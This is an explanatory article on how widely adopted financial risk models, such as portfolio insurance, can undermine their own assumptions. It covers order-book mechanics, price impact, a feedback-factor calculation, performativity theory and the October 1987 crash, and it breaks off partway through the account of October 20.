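# Financial risk models whose wide use undermined their own assumptions

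## How trades move prices and what a risk model takes as given

A financial risk model estimates how much an investor could lose and turns that estimate into a rule about how much the investor may hold or must sell immediately. Banks, pension funds and hedge funds (private investment funds that often trade with borrowed money) have relied on such models for decades.

Some of these models work only while their users make up a small part of the market, because each relies on an assumption such as that there will always be a buyer. When many investors follow the same model, they may all try to sell at once, and there may not be enough buyers. Economists and regulators have looked for this pattern in portfolio insurance, a rule for selling stocks as prices fall, which large funds followed before the crash of October 1987. They have also looked for it in the Value-at-Risk limits that banks place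 on their traders, in the losses of computer-driven funds in August 2007, and in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence, because many firms can run the same AI model. How much blame the financial models deserve is often disputed, and understanding the disputes requires knowing how a market sets prices.

### The order book

Most large stock exchanges run a continuous double auction. As Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo (2008) explain in *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand*, participants post the prices and quantities at which they will trade, they can change or cancel these orders at any moment, and the rules treat buyers and sellers alike. Traders can send two kinds of order. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in a list, the order book, if nobody will trade at that price yet. A market order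 trades at once, at whatever prices are available in the order book. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer will pay, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them.

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, defines a market maker as a professional with an obligation to buy when there are excess sell orders and to sell when there are excess buy orders. Market makers ask a higher price than they bid, and the difference pays them for the risk of holding stock they did not especially want. According to the glossary, people in the futures industry also use the term more loosely for traders who speculate with their own money and in doing so give others someone to trade with, though these traders may have no obligation to stay in the market.

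Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

| Buy orders: price | Shares wanted | Sell orders: price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99.90 | 500 | $100.10 | 500 |
| $99.80 | 700 | $100.20 | 800 |
| $99.60 | 800 | $100.40 | 900 |
| $99.30 | 1,000 | $100.70 | 1,000 |
| $98.90 | 1,000 | $101.10 | 1,000 |

Someone who sells 200 shares with a market order gets $99.90 for each. The bid stays at $99.90, where buy orders for 300 shares remain.

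Someone who sells 2,000 shares fills the three best buy orders in turn: 500 shares at $99.90, 700 at $99.80 and 800 at $99.60. The seller receives an average of just under $99.75 a share, and the best remaining bid is $99.30. If another holder sends an identical order before any new buyers arrive, it fills the last 2,000 shares of demand at $99.30 and $98.90. That seller receives an average of $99.10, about 65 cents a share less than the first. No buy orders remain, although nothing has happened to the company.

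Liquidity is how easily traders can sell an asset quickly without lowering its price much. Market depth is the quantity they can sell or buy before the price moves by a given amount. In the example, selling 2,000 shares lowers the bid by 60 cents. Price impact is the change in price that a trade causes, and it depends on both market depth and the size of the trade. If every buy order in the table were half as large, selling 2,000 shares would fill all of them and fetch an average of $99.42 per share.

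### How far a real sale moves the price

Real order books are thinner than trading volume suggests. According to *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010), a day's trading in a large US company was roughly 0.1% of the company's value, and the orders waiting at any instant were only about 1% of that day's trading, so the book held about 0.001% of the company. A fund that wanted to buy 1% of the company needed on the order of a thousand separate trades. Large investors split their orders this way, sometimes over months, and rely on the book to refill between trades.

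Depth also changes with conditions. Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026), a broker's own survey of US stock trading, reports that average depth was 32% lower in April 2026 than in January 2025, while share prices mostly rose.

Researchers have found a fairly regular relation between the size of an order and its impact. It involves volatility, the usual size of a price's ups and downs: a stock with a daily volatility of 2% moves by less than 2% on roughly two days in three. The relation, which specialists call the square-root law, is

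impact = c × σ × √(Q / V)

where σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q the size of the order, V the number of shares that change hands in a day, and c a constant near one. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, checked it on all the liquid stocks of the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with records that let them follow individual trading accounts. Averaged over 2,299 stock records, the exponent came out at 0.489, very close to one half, and c at 0.842. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, reports a similar fit for Apple shares, though for that one stock only and with orders that he had to piece together from anonymous data.

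With the Tokyo average for c and a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.17%, and an order four times as large moves it by about 0.34%. Under the formula, selling costs more in a volatile market because the impact of a given order doubles when volatility doubles, and it grows further if volume falls sharply. But the formula describes average impact, mostly on ordinary days, so it is of little use for predicting the impact in an hour when buyers withdraw.

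The reason a sale moves the price is less settled, and it matters to anyone who has to sell. The standard view in finance is that prices respond to the information that trades carry, so a sale lowers the price because the seller may know something bad. If so, a sale that everyone knew was forced should lower the price only a little. Bouchaud and colleagues doubt this because modern order books are mostly anonymous, so other traders can hardly tell an informed seller from one who just needs cash. They argue that fluctuations in supply and demand explain most of the data. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo records that identify the trader, finds further support for a mechanical origin of price impact. If this view is right, a computer rule that sells only because the price has fallen will push the price down much as bad news would.

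### Borrowing, futures and options

Leverage is an investor's assets divided by the investor's own capital. A fund with $10 million of its own that borrows $90 million and buys $100 million of stock has a leverage of 10. If the stock falls by 5%, the $5 million loss halves the fund's capital and raises its leverage to 19, since it now holds $95 million of stock with $5 million of capital. To get back to 10, the fund has to sell $45 million of stock in a market that has just dropped. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), leverage at US hedge funds was near its all-time high this spring, with most of it in a small number of large funds.

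Lenders and exchanges protect themselves with margin, the cash or collateral that a trader deposits against losses. When losses reduce the deposit to a set minimum, the broker issues a margin call, a demand to top it up. The deadline can be short. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that traders in the US futures markets of the 1980s had an hour to meet a call made during the day, and that the exchanges collected from losing positions before they paid winning ones. A trader who cannot find the cash has to close the position, which means selling if the trader owns the asset.

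A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. One who sells at $100 and buys back at $90 makes $10 a share; if the price rises to $130 instead, the loss is $30 a share. Short sellers who are forced to close their positions have to buy shares, so a rush to close positions can drive some prices up while it drives others down.

An index future is a contract whose value follows a stock index, such as the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large US companies. The buyer and seller settle in cash on a fixed date. The smallest S&P contract at the Chicago exchange company CME Group is worth $5 times the index, or $35,000 when the index is at 7,000. CME Group's *Understanding E-mini S&P 500 Futures* gives the initial margin, or opening deposit, on the standard contract as about 5%. At that rate, the buyer of the smallest contract deposits $1,750, and a 1% fall in the index costs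 the buyer $350, a fifth of the deposit.

A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. When it expires, a put with a fixed price of $90 is worth $10 if the stock trades at $80, and nothing if it trades at $95. Investors who own the stock can therefore use puts to insure against a fall in its price.

Futures and stocks trade in different places, but index arbitrage keeps their prices close. Suppose heavy selling pushes the future down to 6,950 while the stocks in the index are still worth 7,000. An arbitrageur buys the future and sells the stocks. The two must be equal on the settlement date, so the arbitrageur gains 50 points wherever the index ends up, ignoring interest and dividends. Buying the future supports its price, and selling the stocks pushes theirs down. A fund that has sold only futures can therefore depress share prices. Carlson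 notes that the trade was harder in this direction for arbitrageurs who did not already own the stocks, because rules restricted short selling.

### What a risk model does

A risk model uses the current prices of assets, their volatilities (estimated from past prices) and the correlations between them. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two prices move together, where 1 means they move in step and 0 means their movements are unrelated. Two holdings of equal size, each with a daily volatility of 2%, have a combined volatility of 1.4% if their correlation is 0 and nearly 2% if it is 0.9. Spreading money across assets therefore reduces risk much only if their correlation stays low.

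A risk model produces a limit or a trading instruction. If a bank allows a trading desk daily swings of about $1 million, and the desk's assets have an estimated daily volatility of 1%, the desk may hold $100 million of them. If the estimate rises to 2%, the limit drops to $50 million, and a desk holding the full $100 million has to sell half. Banks use Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability, in much the same way. The models behind portfolio insurance gave instructions instead, specifying how much of a portfolio should be in stocks and how much in cash at each level of the market.

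A risk model's inputs do not include the number of other investors who run the same model. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, trace this omission to treating risk as a game against nature. A gambler at roulette can work out the odds from past spins because no bet changes where the ball lands. They argue that risk models treat the market as roulette when it is closer to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. They call the part of risk that market participants produce themselves endogenous risk, as opposed to shocks from outside. In later work with Zigrand, they attribute much of the volatility in crises to feedback effects "hardwired into the system".

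### Three assumptions that suit a small user

These models often assume that the user's own trades do not move prices (the price-taker assumption), that buyers will be there when the user wants to sell, and that other traders act independently. All three assumptions are nearly true for one small user.

The Federal Reserve valued the US stock market at about $83 trillion at the end of 2025, so a fund with $100 million in US shares owns about one part in 830,000 of it. If the fund sells 0.01% of a stock's daily volume, and if the square-root law holds for an order that small, the price of a $100 share moves by less than two cents. Any estimate of volatility has errors that matter far more, so including this effect would complicate a risk model for no benefit.

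The assumption that a seller will find buyers comes from ordinary experience. Market makers make money by standing ready to trade, and the order book normally refills soon after each sale. A seller of 200 shares needs only one willing buyer. But nobody can tell from past prices how many buyers there would have been for a much larger quantity, because each recorded price applies only to the amount actually traded.

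Independence makes the other two assumptions plausible, because independent orders largely cancel. Imagine 10,000 traders who each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell 100 shares. Their orders add up to a million shares, but the typical gap between buying and selling is only about 10,000, which the market absorbs easily. If they all sell, the gap is the full million, a hundred times as large. Danielsson and Shin expect "little or no feedback" when a trader is small or when the active traders hold diverse positions.

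Even in calm markets, trades are only approximately independent. Bouchaud and colleagues report that in every stock market researchers had studied, buying tends to follow buying and selling tends to follow selling, a pattern that persists for weeks or even months. They attribute this mainly to large investors splitting big orders into many pieces. Such order splitting is much less threatening than many investors following the same rule.

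Danielsson and Shin grant that the roulette view does little harm in normal conditions. But they argue that risk models exist for abnormal conditions, so good performance on quiet days is weak evidence for the models. They compare the problem to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so much on its opening day in June 2000 that it had to close for more than eighteen months. Each walker pushes a bridge slightly from side to side, and the engineers had reason to think that the pushes of a crowd walking at random would cancel out. But when the deck moved, everybody adjusted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly as the number of people on the bridge rose to 156, then grew sharply when ten more joined them.

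## How adoption can make a model's assumption false

A trading rule can work well until slightly too many people use it, just as London's Millennium Bridge was steady until slightly too many people walked on it. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of that threshold for a trading rule.

Take an invented rule. For every 1% that share prices fall, a fund sells 2% of the shares it started with. Its trustees expect this to limit their losses, because the fund owns less stock as the market drops. They get that protection only if the fund can sell close to the last quoted price, which one small fund usually can. It takes four conditions for the rule's popularity to spoil it:

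1. What users want from the model depends on an assumption about the market, here that they can sell near the quoted price. A fund that bought a put option would rely on the option seller's ability to pay, and would not have to sell shares in a falling market.
2. The assumption holds while few investors use the model. If it was false for the first user too, the model was simply wrong, and its spread only added to the number of people it hurt.
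3. Users trade in the same direction at about the same time when markets are under stress. This fails if they react at different prices or over different periods, or if some of them have to buy after a fall.
4. Their combined trades are large against market depth. Plenty of buyers with ready cash would prevent this, and so would users who could afford to sell over months.

When all four conditions hold, users can sell near the quoted price on ordinary days but not in a steep fall, which is the event they adopted the rule for.

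### The feedback factor

Suppose the rule's users hold a share *a* of the market and sell *s*% of their holdings for each 1% fall in price. Suppose also that selling 1% of the market lowers the price by *m*%. A 1% fall then makes users sell *a* × *s* percent of the market, which lowers the price by a further *g* percent, where

g = a × s × m

This *g* is the feedback factor, the further fall as a fraction of the fall that set it off. The further fall triggers more selling, and so on. As long as *g* is below 1, a first fall of *d* grows to

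d + gd + g²d + … = d / (1 − g)

The result is a fixed point, the one fall that is just large enough to trigger the sales that complete it.

Let *s* be 2, as in the invented rule, and *m* be 5. If users hold 5% of the market, a first fall of 3% makes them sell 6% of their holdings, or 0.3% of the market. That lowers the price by another 1.5%, the next round by 0.75%, and the total comes to 6%. Other shares of the market give these results:

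| Users' share of the market (a) | Feedback factor (g) | A first fall of 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 6% |
| 8% | 0.8 | 15% |
| 9% | 0.9 | 30% |
| 10% | 1.0 | no finite limit |

Raising adoption from 8% to 9% doubles the total fall in price. At 10%, each round of selling lowers the price by as much as the round before, so the total fall keeps growing.

With 9% adoption, a fund that followed the rule and managed to sell steadily as the price fell would lose about 21% on the shares it started with, compared with 3% if nobody had followed the rule. But a fund that dropped the rule while the others kept it would lose the full 30%, so each fund has a reason to keep following a rule that leaves all of them worse off.

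The problem is hard to notice early because *s* and *m* both vary with market conditions. Many investors sell only after a price or a measure of risk crosses a set limit, so *s* stays near zero until a bad day, and *m* is usually lowest when markets are calm. If both were constant, an initial fall of 0.1% on a quiet day would grow to 1% at 9% adoption, and people would notice.

### Depth under stress, and what the sum leaves out

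Market makers lose money when the price moves against them before they can resell. According to *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, limit orders are profitable only if the spread is larger than the volatility, so market makers cancel orders or widen the spread when volatility rises. Trades then move the price further, which raises volatility again. Suppose this halves market depth, raising *m* from 5 to 10. If the model's users hold 5% of the market, their selling would have turned a 3% fall into a 6% one before the change, but now the sum has no limit. A safe level of adoption estimated from calm markets will therefore be too high.

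The linear sum also leaves out several things that would make the fall smaller, including the fact that users eventually run out of shares to sell. If they own 10% of the market and sell all of it, their selling lowers the price by 50% at *m* = 5, so the total fall is finite, at 53%.

Impact may also grow more slowly than the amount sold. Suppose it grows with the square root of that amount, as it does for single orders, and selling the first 1% of the market still lowers prices by 5%. Then a 3% fall becomes 4.5% when users hold 1% of the market and only about 10% when they hold 10%, and the fall stays finite at any level of adoption. Feedback is stronger than in the linear calculation at low adoption and much weaker at high adoption. It is unclear which curve suits a market-wide sale, because the evidence for the square root comes from individual investors' orders. *The endogenous dynamics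 of markets* accepts that a linear, lasting impact may be a fair approximation over a day or longer, but says researchers still have to show this.

The impact of a single trade also fades as the order book refills. The sum doesn't account for timing, so it gives the same result for sales spread over a month as for sales made in an hour, when buyers have no time to respond.

Other omitted factors make the fall larger. The sum counts only the rule's users, but a falling price also triggers margin calls for people who don't use the rule and frightens others into selling.

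### How far the whole market moves

The value of 5 for *m* comes from *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021). Gabaix and Koijen estimate that an investor who moves $1 from bonds into US stocks raises the total value of the stock market by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. They treat the effect as symmetric, so selling 1% of the market lowers its value by about 5%. They write that most earlier models imply an effect about 100 times smaller.

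Gabaix and Koijen's explanation is that few investors are free to buy when others sell. A fund that must keep 80% of its money in stocks might hold $80 of stocks and $20 of bonds. If share prices fall by 5%, it has $76 of stocks and is worth $96. Eighty percent of $96 is $76.80, so the fund buys 80 cents' worth of stock, about 1% of what it holds. If all buyers were like this fund, prices would have to fall by 5% for them to absorb a sale of 1% of the market. Funds that hold only stocks cannot buy more, because they have no bonds to sell. Hedge funds could, but Gabaix and Koijen estimate that they hold less than 5% of the market and note that they tend to reduce their holdings in bad times.

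The effect is hard to measure because investors both move prices and react to them. Gabaix and Koijen looked for changes in large institutions' holdings that factors common to all investors could not explain, then measured how prices responded to those changes. They kept the figure of $5 in a later revision (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023).

Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, reaches a similar order of magnitude from a theory of the order book. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) explains that few investors are willing to trade close to the current price, even counting those who have not yet posted an order, so a moderate flow uses up what they are willing to trade. In Bouchaud's theory, the effect grows with volatility, which supports a higher *m* in a crisis, but shrinks as a larger part of the market changes hands each day. Trading can also surge in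 a crash, so the two influences may act in opposite directions.

*This piece is proving to have legs* (2021), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that the hypothesis seems to imply excess returns. If flows push prices so far, a patient investor should be able to profit by trading against them, and economists generally expect competition to remove such opportunities. Tight mandates and small hedge funds partly answer this objection, but they do not explain why more money has not gone to investors who could make these trades. *Marketron games* (2025), a paper that adopts the hypothesis in its own model, says that researchers in this field assume linear impact mostly because it keeps the mathematics manageable, not because the data support it.

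The danger depends heavily on the true value of *m*. With *s* at 2, the linear sum has no limit once the rule's share of the market reaches about 17% if *m* is 3, or about 6% if *m* is 8. If the older models are right and *m* is near 0.05, a rule that every investor followed would turn a 3% fall into only 3.3%. The evidence for a large effect seems good enough to take the danger seriously, but not to say where the threshold is. These values of *m* are also for the stock market as a whole. For single stocks, recent estimates imply a fall of only about 1% when investors sell 1% of a company, because buyers can easily switch from a similar stock into the cheaper one.

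### Models that change markets

Milton Friedman called economic theory an engine for analyzing the world, not a photograph of it. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that finance theory was an engine in a stronger sense, because it changed the markets it described. He calls this "performativity", a word from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that someone who says "I apologize" is making an apology, not describing one.

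In MacKenzie's classification, the weakest kind of performativity requires only that people in markets use a piece of economics. Their use of it may also affect the market. MacKenzie calls this "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when it brings the market closer to the model, and "counterperformativity" when it takes the market further away.

His main example of a model that became more accurate is Black–Scholes, a formula for option prices that its inventors published in 1973. When an options exchange opened in Chicago that April, one trader found prices 30 to 40% above the formula's, but they soon fell. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, describes a pricing service that Fischer Black sold to traders, with instructions for finding pairs of options on the same shares that were priced inconsistently according to the formula. Traders bought the cheaper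 option and sold the more expensive one, which brought the prices into line. But the new exchange also made sellers compete openly for the first time, and MacKenzie and Bamford say nobody can be certain how much of the fall in prices this competition caused.

The same formula later guided portfolio insurance, which sells as prices fall. The direction of the effect depends on the trades that a model leads to. Traders who buy shares that look cheap under the model pull prices toward the model's values, while traders who sell because prices have dropped push them down further. The feedback factor *g* is negative when users buy as prices fall. If users with 5% of the market bought 2% more shares for each 1% fall, *g* would be −0.5, and a 3% fall would shrink to 2%.

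MacKenzie and Bamford distinguish counterperformativity from ordinary error. Financial models often have flaws, but the term applies only when using a model helps create conditions that contradict it. One test is whether the model would have worked well for a single user. Counterperformativity also differs from the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that statistical relations break down when a government changes policy because people adjust to the new policy. With counterperformativity, users can keep following the same rule and still change the market because there are so many of them. Computer scientists study the related problem of forecasts that alter what they forecast, which they call "performative prediction".

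Counterperformativity covers more cases than the four conditions do. MacKenzie and Bamford include the gaming of models as well as hedging that worsens a price fall. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies let banks download their rating software, and banks searched for the riskiest package of loans that would still get a high rating. The agencies' assumptions about defaults had been defensible based on past experience, but these packages made the assumptions false without anyone having to sell anything.

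Users can also exploit the effect on purpose. The clearinghouse for US exchange-traded options, which guarantees trades and collects margin, became worried about risk models based on the bell curve. Under such a model, an extreme price move is nearly impossible, so when one happens, the estimate of risk jumps, and the resulting margin calls can force more trading. Hoping to make the market safer, the clearinghouse switched to a distribution in which extreme moves are fairly likely. Its estimates then change little after a shock, so margin rises less. In the terms used above, this lowers *s*.

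Some critics think the theory is too weak to be interesting. Healy (2006), in *mackenzies engine*, points out that markets exist only because people act in certain ways, so in a weak sense all economics is "performed", as any social practice is. This is a fair criticism of the weakest kind of performativity in MacKenzie's classification, but it applies less to counterperformativity, which is a specific claim that could be false.

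Others think the performativity thesis claims too much. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) examines the US government's auctions of radio spectrum, which are often cited as an example of economists making their theories real, and concludes that the auctions did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way. It mainly criticizes Michel Callon, the French sociologist whose work MacKenzie builds on.

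In *Performativity*, Mäki (2013) objects to applying that word to pricing formulas. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, whereas a pricing formula affects a market only through a long chain of causes, as people learn it, trust it and trade on it. MacKenzie and Bamford accept this and describe their work as history and social science, concerned with causes. They seem right to do so, and the theory loses little except its link to Austin, but each case then needs evidence of cause and effect.

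Evidence that a model's adoption made its assumptions false is hard to get. MacKenzie would like to compare markets with and without a model, but those markets usually differ in other ways too. Comparing prices before and after the model spread has the same problem, because other things may have changed in the meantime. For instance, option prices stopped fitting Black–Scholes after the crash of October 1987, as one would expect if portfolio insurance had undermined the formula, but a crash with another cause could have had the same result. MacKenzie (2006), in an article on option theory, therefore says only that if portfolio insurance made the crash worse, it was a case of counterperformativity.

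## Portfolio insurance and the assumption of continuous trading

Portfolio insurance and the Black–Scholes formula both came from the discovery that a trader can copy an option with shares and cash. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes used the copy to find the option's fair price, because any difference in price between an option and its copy offers an easy profit. A few years later, Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, saw that a fund could protect its shares by copying a put option instead of buying one.

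### How to copy a put

Suppose a share costs $100 today and can only be worth $110 or $90 tomorrow. A put that gives the right to sell the share for $100 tomorrow will be worth nothing or $10. To copy it, a trader sells half a share short for $50 and adds $5, which makes $55 in cash. If the share goes to $110, buying back the half share costs all $55. If it goes to $90, buying it back costs $45, which leaves $10. In both cases the trader put in $5 and ends up with what the put would pay, so the put should cost $5 too.

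The copy matches the put's payoff only at the two prices the trader planned for. If the share drops to $80, the put pays $20, but the trader has $15 left after buying back the half share for $40.

Leland's colleague Mark Rubinstein helped turn chains of such steps into a standard way to value options, as Leland recounts in the University of California Academic Senate's *Mark Rubinstein* (2020), an obituary. Black and Scholes made the steps infinitely short, so that the trader adjusts the position continuously and the price never moves far between trades. To copy one share plus one put, when cash earns no interest, the trader holds N(d₁) shares, where

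d₁ = [ln(S / K) + σ²T / 2] / (σ√T)

and keeps K × N(σ√T − d₁) in cash. S is the share price, K the put's fixed price, T the time left in years and σ the yearly volatility. N(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. N(d₁) is the hedge ratio, the number of shares the copy needs at that moment.

Take a price and a floor of $100, one year to go and a volatility of 20%. Then d₁ is 0.1 and N(d₁) is 0.54, so the investor starts with 0.54 shares and $53.98 in cash. If the price changes while there is still about a year left, the formula gives new holdings:

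| Share price | Shares held | Cash | Value of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 0.72 | $35.33 | $114.29 |
| $100 | 0.54 | $53.98 | $107.97 |
| $90 | 0.33 | $73.46 | $103.59 |
| $80 | 0.15 | $88.80 | $101.19 |

The investor buys as the price rises and sells as it falls, and the value of the copy never drops below $100. The protection costs $7.97, the difference between the $107.97 the investor puts in and the price of one share. The investor also gives up some of the gains. *Investments*, a set of lecture notes from Washington University in St. Louis, gives the final value of an insured portfolio as the larger of a floor and a fixed fraction of what the same money would have been worth in the market. Here that fraction is about 93%. If the share ends the year at $120, the insured investor has $120, while someone who put all $107.97 into shares has $129.56.

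### Where the two assumptions enter

Suppose the price falls from $100 to $80 with no chance to trade on the way. The investor still holds 0.54 shares, now worth $43.19, and the original $53.98 in cash. The total is about $3 below the floor, and selling the remaining shares cannot recover the shortfall. One trade at $90 would have left the investor with $99.22, and many small trades on the way down would have left nearly the $101.19 in the table. The floor therefore depends on continuous prices, with a buyer at every level between $100 and $80.

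The price-taker assumption is harder to spot. The formula treats σ as a property of the market that the investor's own trades cannot change. Copying a put costs money because the investor sells after falls and buys after rises. If the price drops to $90 and then returns to $100, an investor who adjusts only at those two prices sells about a fifth of a share at $90 and buys it back at $100, for a loss of about $2. The $7.97 is in effect the formula's estimate of all such losses over a year with 20% volatility. At 30% volatility, the estimate rises to $11.92. If many investors sell as prices fall and buy as they rise, their trades can raise volatility, and all of them then pay more than they planned.

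The cost mattered because copying was supposed to be cheaper than buying. Constan, in *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, recalls that sellers of puts charged more than theory suggested for protection against a steep fall. If they priced the put as though volatility were 25%, it would cost $9.95, so an investor who copied it in a market with 20% volatility would save about $2. (Constan's memory may be off here, since option prices generally matched the formula until after the crash.)

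Two years before the crash, Rubinstein (1985), in *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance*, strictly defined "true" portfolio insurance as having zero probability of a loss and a return that depends only on where the market ends up. A put option meets that standard if its seller can pay, but a put replicated through trading meets it only if prices move in small steps and volatility stays at the expected level.

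### How the strategy spread

Leland had the idea during a sleepless night in September 1976, according to the South China Morning Post's *Still believer*, which draws on Peter Bernstein's book *Capital Ideas*. In the early 1980s, he and Rubinstein founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein (LOR) with John O'Brien, a finance professional, and the firm sold the trading rule to pension funds and other large investors. Bruce Jacobs, a fund manager and critic of the product, recalled in a roundtable posted by his firm, Jacobs Levy Equity Management, that LOR had no competitors in 1982. He also complained that the marketing made portfolio insurance sound like a free lunch.

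Few customers had reason to test that promise over the next five years. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, rose from 777 in August 1982 to 2,722 in August 1987. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up after the crash under the banker Nicholas Brady, found that the strategy helped push prices up. Pension fund managers who adopted it typically bought more stock, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

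The Brady task force estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of assets at the time of the crash, after growing more than fourfold in 1987. Leland's obituary of Rubinstein gives an estimate of $100 billion by the middle of that year. The task force's figures for household wealth imply that all US shares were worth about $3.75 trillion, so the insured assets equaled only around 2% of that total.

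That should have been fairly safe by the previous section's arithmetic. The typical model, according to the task force, called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, much like the invented rule of selling 2% for each 1% fall. With *a* at 2%, *s* at 2 and *m* at 5, the feedback factor is 0.2, and a 10% fall grows to 12.5%. But this calculation leaves out the speed of selling and any loss of market depth as the selling continues.

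Most insurers sold index futures instead of shares, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. Several of the firms running the programs had no authority to trade their clients' shares. An investor with all $107.97 in stock could reach the position in the example by selling futures on half of it.

On October 12, a week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance in a falling market "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks", as Carlson notes in his history of the crash. The worry was that many investors would sell shares and futures at the same time.

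### Three days of falling behind

The fall began with ordinary bad news on Wednesday, October 14, when the government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than markets expected. The dollar fell, and the yield on 30-year government bonds rose above 10% for the first time in two years, which made shares less attractive. The same morning, members of a House committee moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and the shares of likely takeover targets dropped.

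The Dow lost 95 points that day, 57 on Thursday and 108 on Friday. Insurers sold more each day, mostly in futures, and index arbitrage passed the pressure on to shares. The task force assembled these figures for the five days:

| Day | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' futures sales | Insurers' share of identified futures sales, excluding local traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed., Oct. 14 | −95 | $0.5 billion | 14% |
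| Thu., Oct. 15 | −57 | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Fri., Oct. 16 | −108 | $2.1 billion | 26% |
| Mon., Oct. 19 | −508 | $4.0 billion | 43% |
| Tue., Oct. 20 | +102 | $2.8 billion | 38% |

Local traders, or "locals", were the futures exchange's market makers. They traded with their own money throughout the day but ended it with small positions, so the last column excludes them and shows portfolio insurers' share of everyone else's selling.

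Even so, portfolio insurers were far behind on their selling. With the market down about 10% by Friday's close, the task force calculated that their models called for at least $12 billion of sales, a fifth of $60 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion. In a case the task force called extreme, one client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday, yet the adviser told it over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

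Part of the delay was deliberate, because insurers had abandoned continuous trading before the market made it impossible. Carlson explains that running the models took time and each trade cost money, so insurers checked their positions periodically and traded in batches, some only at the end of the day. Waiting saved them from selling at a low and buying back at a high an hour later when the market bounced up and down, but it left them with too much stock when the market fell for days, as in the jump from $100 to $80.

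Other traders could work out roughly how much the insurers still had to sell. Some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply after the insurers' selling pushed prices down. On Friday, the most aggressive trading firms sold $1.4 billion of stock and bought $1.1 billion. A few mutual funds also had more shares to sell, because their customers had asked on Friday to withdraw $750 million more than the funds had raised by selling shares.

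### Monday, October 19

By midday in London on Monday, share prices there were down 10%. In Chicago, S&P 500 futures opened at 9:30 New York time under heavy selling, and in the first half hour a few portfolio insurers sold futures worth nearly $400 million.

The New York Stock Exchange had more trouble opening. It assigned each stock to a specialist, a dealer required to keep trading orderly by buying and selling on their own account. Specialists now faced far more sell orders than buy orders. Before the opening, almost $500 million of sell orders had piled up in DOT, the computer system that sent orders to the trading floor, and many specialists waited up to an hour to start trading. At 10:00, stocks making up 30% of the S&P 500 by value had still not opened, according to figures from the US securities regulator that Carlson cites.

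The S&P 500 and the Dow use each stock's most recent price, so for unopened stocks they still reflected Friday's close. Futures seemed to be trading at a record discount to shares, and arbitrageurs sent in orders to sell shares at whatever price they could get, planning to buy futures afterwards. The stocks opened far lower, and much of the discount disappeared. At about 10:50, arbitrageurs who had sold for less than they expected rushed to buy futures, which set off a rally that lasted around an hour.

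Some prices jumped, which the formula assumed would not happen. Shares in two large companies opened at about 10:30, down 17% and 19% from Friday's close, then recovered roughly 80% of the loss within an hour. As the shares fell, an insurer could not have sold them at any price between Friday's close and the opening price.

From 11:40 to 2:00, insurers sold futures worth about $1.3 billion and shares worth about $900 million, while the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. One insurance client had decided in the morning that the futures market alone could not absorb its sales. It sold about $1.1 billion in baskets of shares, in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each, and stopped around 2:00.

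Index arbitrage then began to break down. DOT was running so late that arbitrageurs could not tell what price they would get for their shares, so some stopped both selling shares and buying futures. Insurers kept selling futures even though some of the main buyers had left the market. The discount grew to 20 index points, roughly a tenth of the futures price, and this time it was mostly real. It frightened potential buyers of shares, because futures prices seemed to signal a further fall, and it made shares look expensive next to futures. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

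The Dow closed at 1,738, down 508 points or 22.6%, and S&P 500 futures fell by 29%. About $21 billion of stock traded on the New York exchange, including just under $2 billion sold by three portfolio insurers' programs. Insurers also sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, more than 40% of futures volume excluding local traders, and three firms accounted for $2.8 billion of those sales. The task force still judged this a small fraction of the sales implied by the insurers' models, which it estimated at $20–30 billion over the whole episode.

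### Tuesday, October 20

Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and the Dow rose nearly 200 points in the first hour. The rally in futures ended at about 10:00, when portfolio insurers and other traders sold heavily again. Futures fell 27% in a little over two hours.

Arbitrageurs would normally have bought futures at such prices, but the New York exchange had barred brokers from using DOT for arbitrage on their own account. The futures discount reached 40 points. At their lowest, futures implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual index was just above 1,700. Rumors that the futures exchange's clearinghouse could not pay its members kept other buyers away. The rumors were false, though two investment banks waited until the afternoon for payments of about $1.5 billion.

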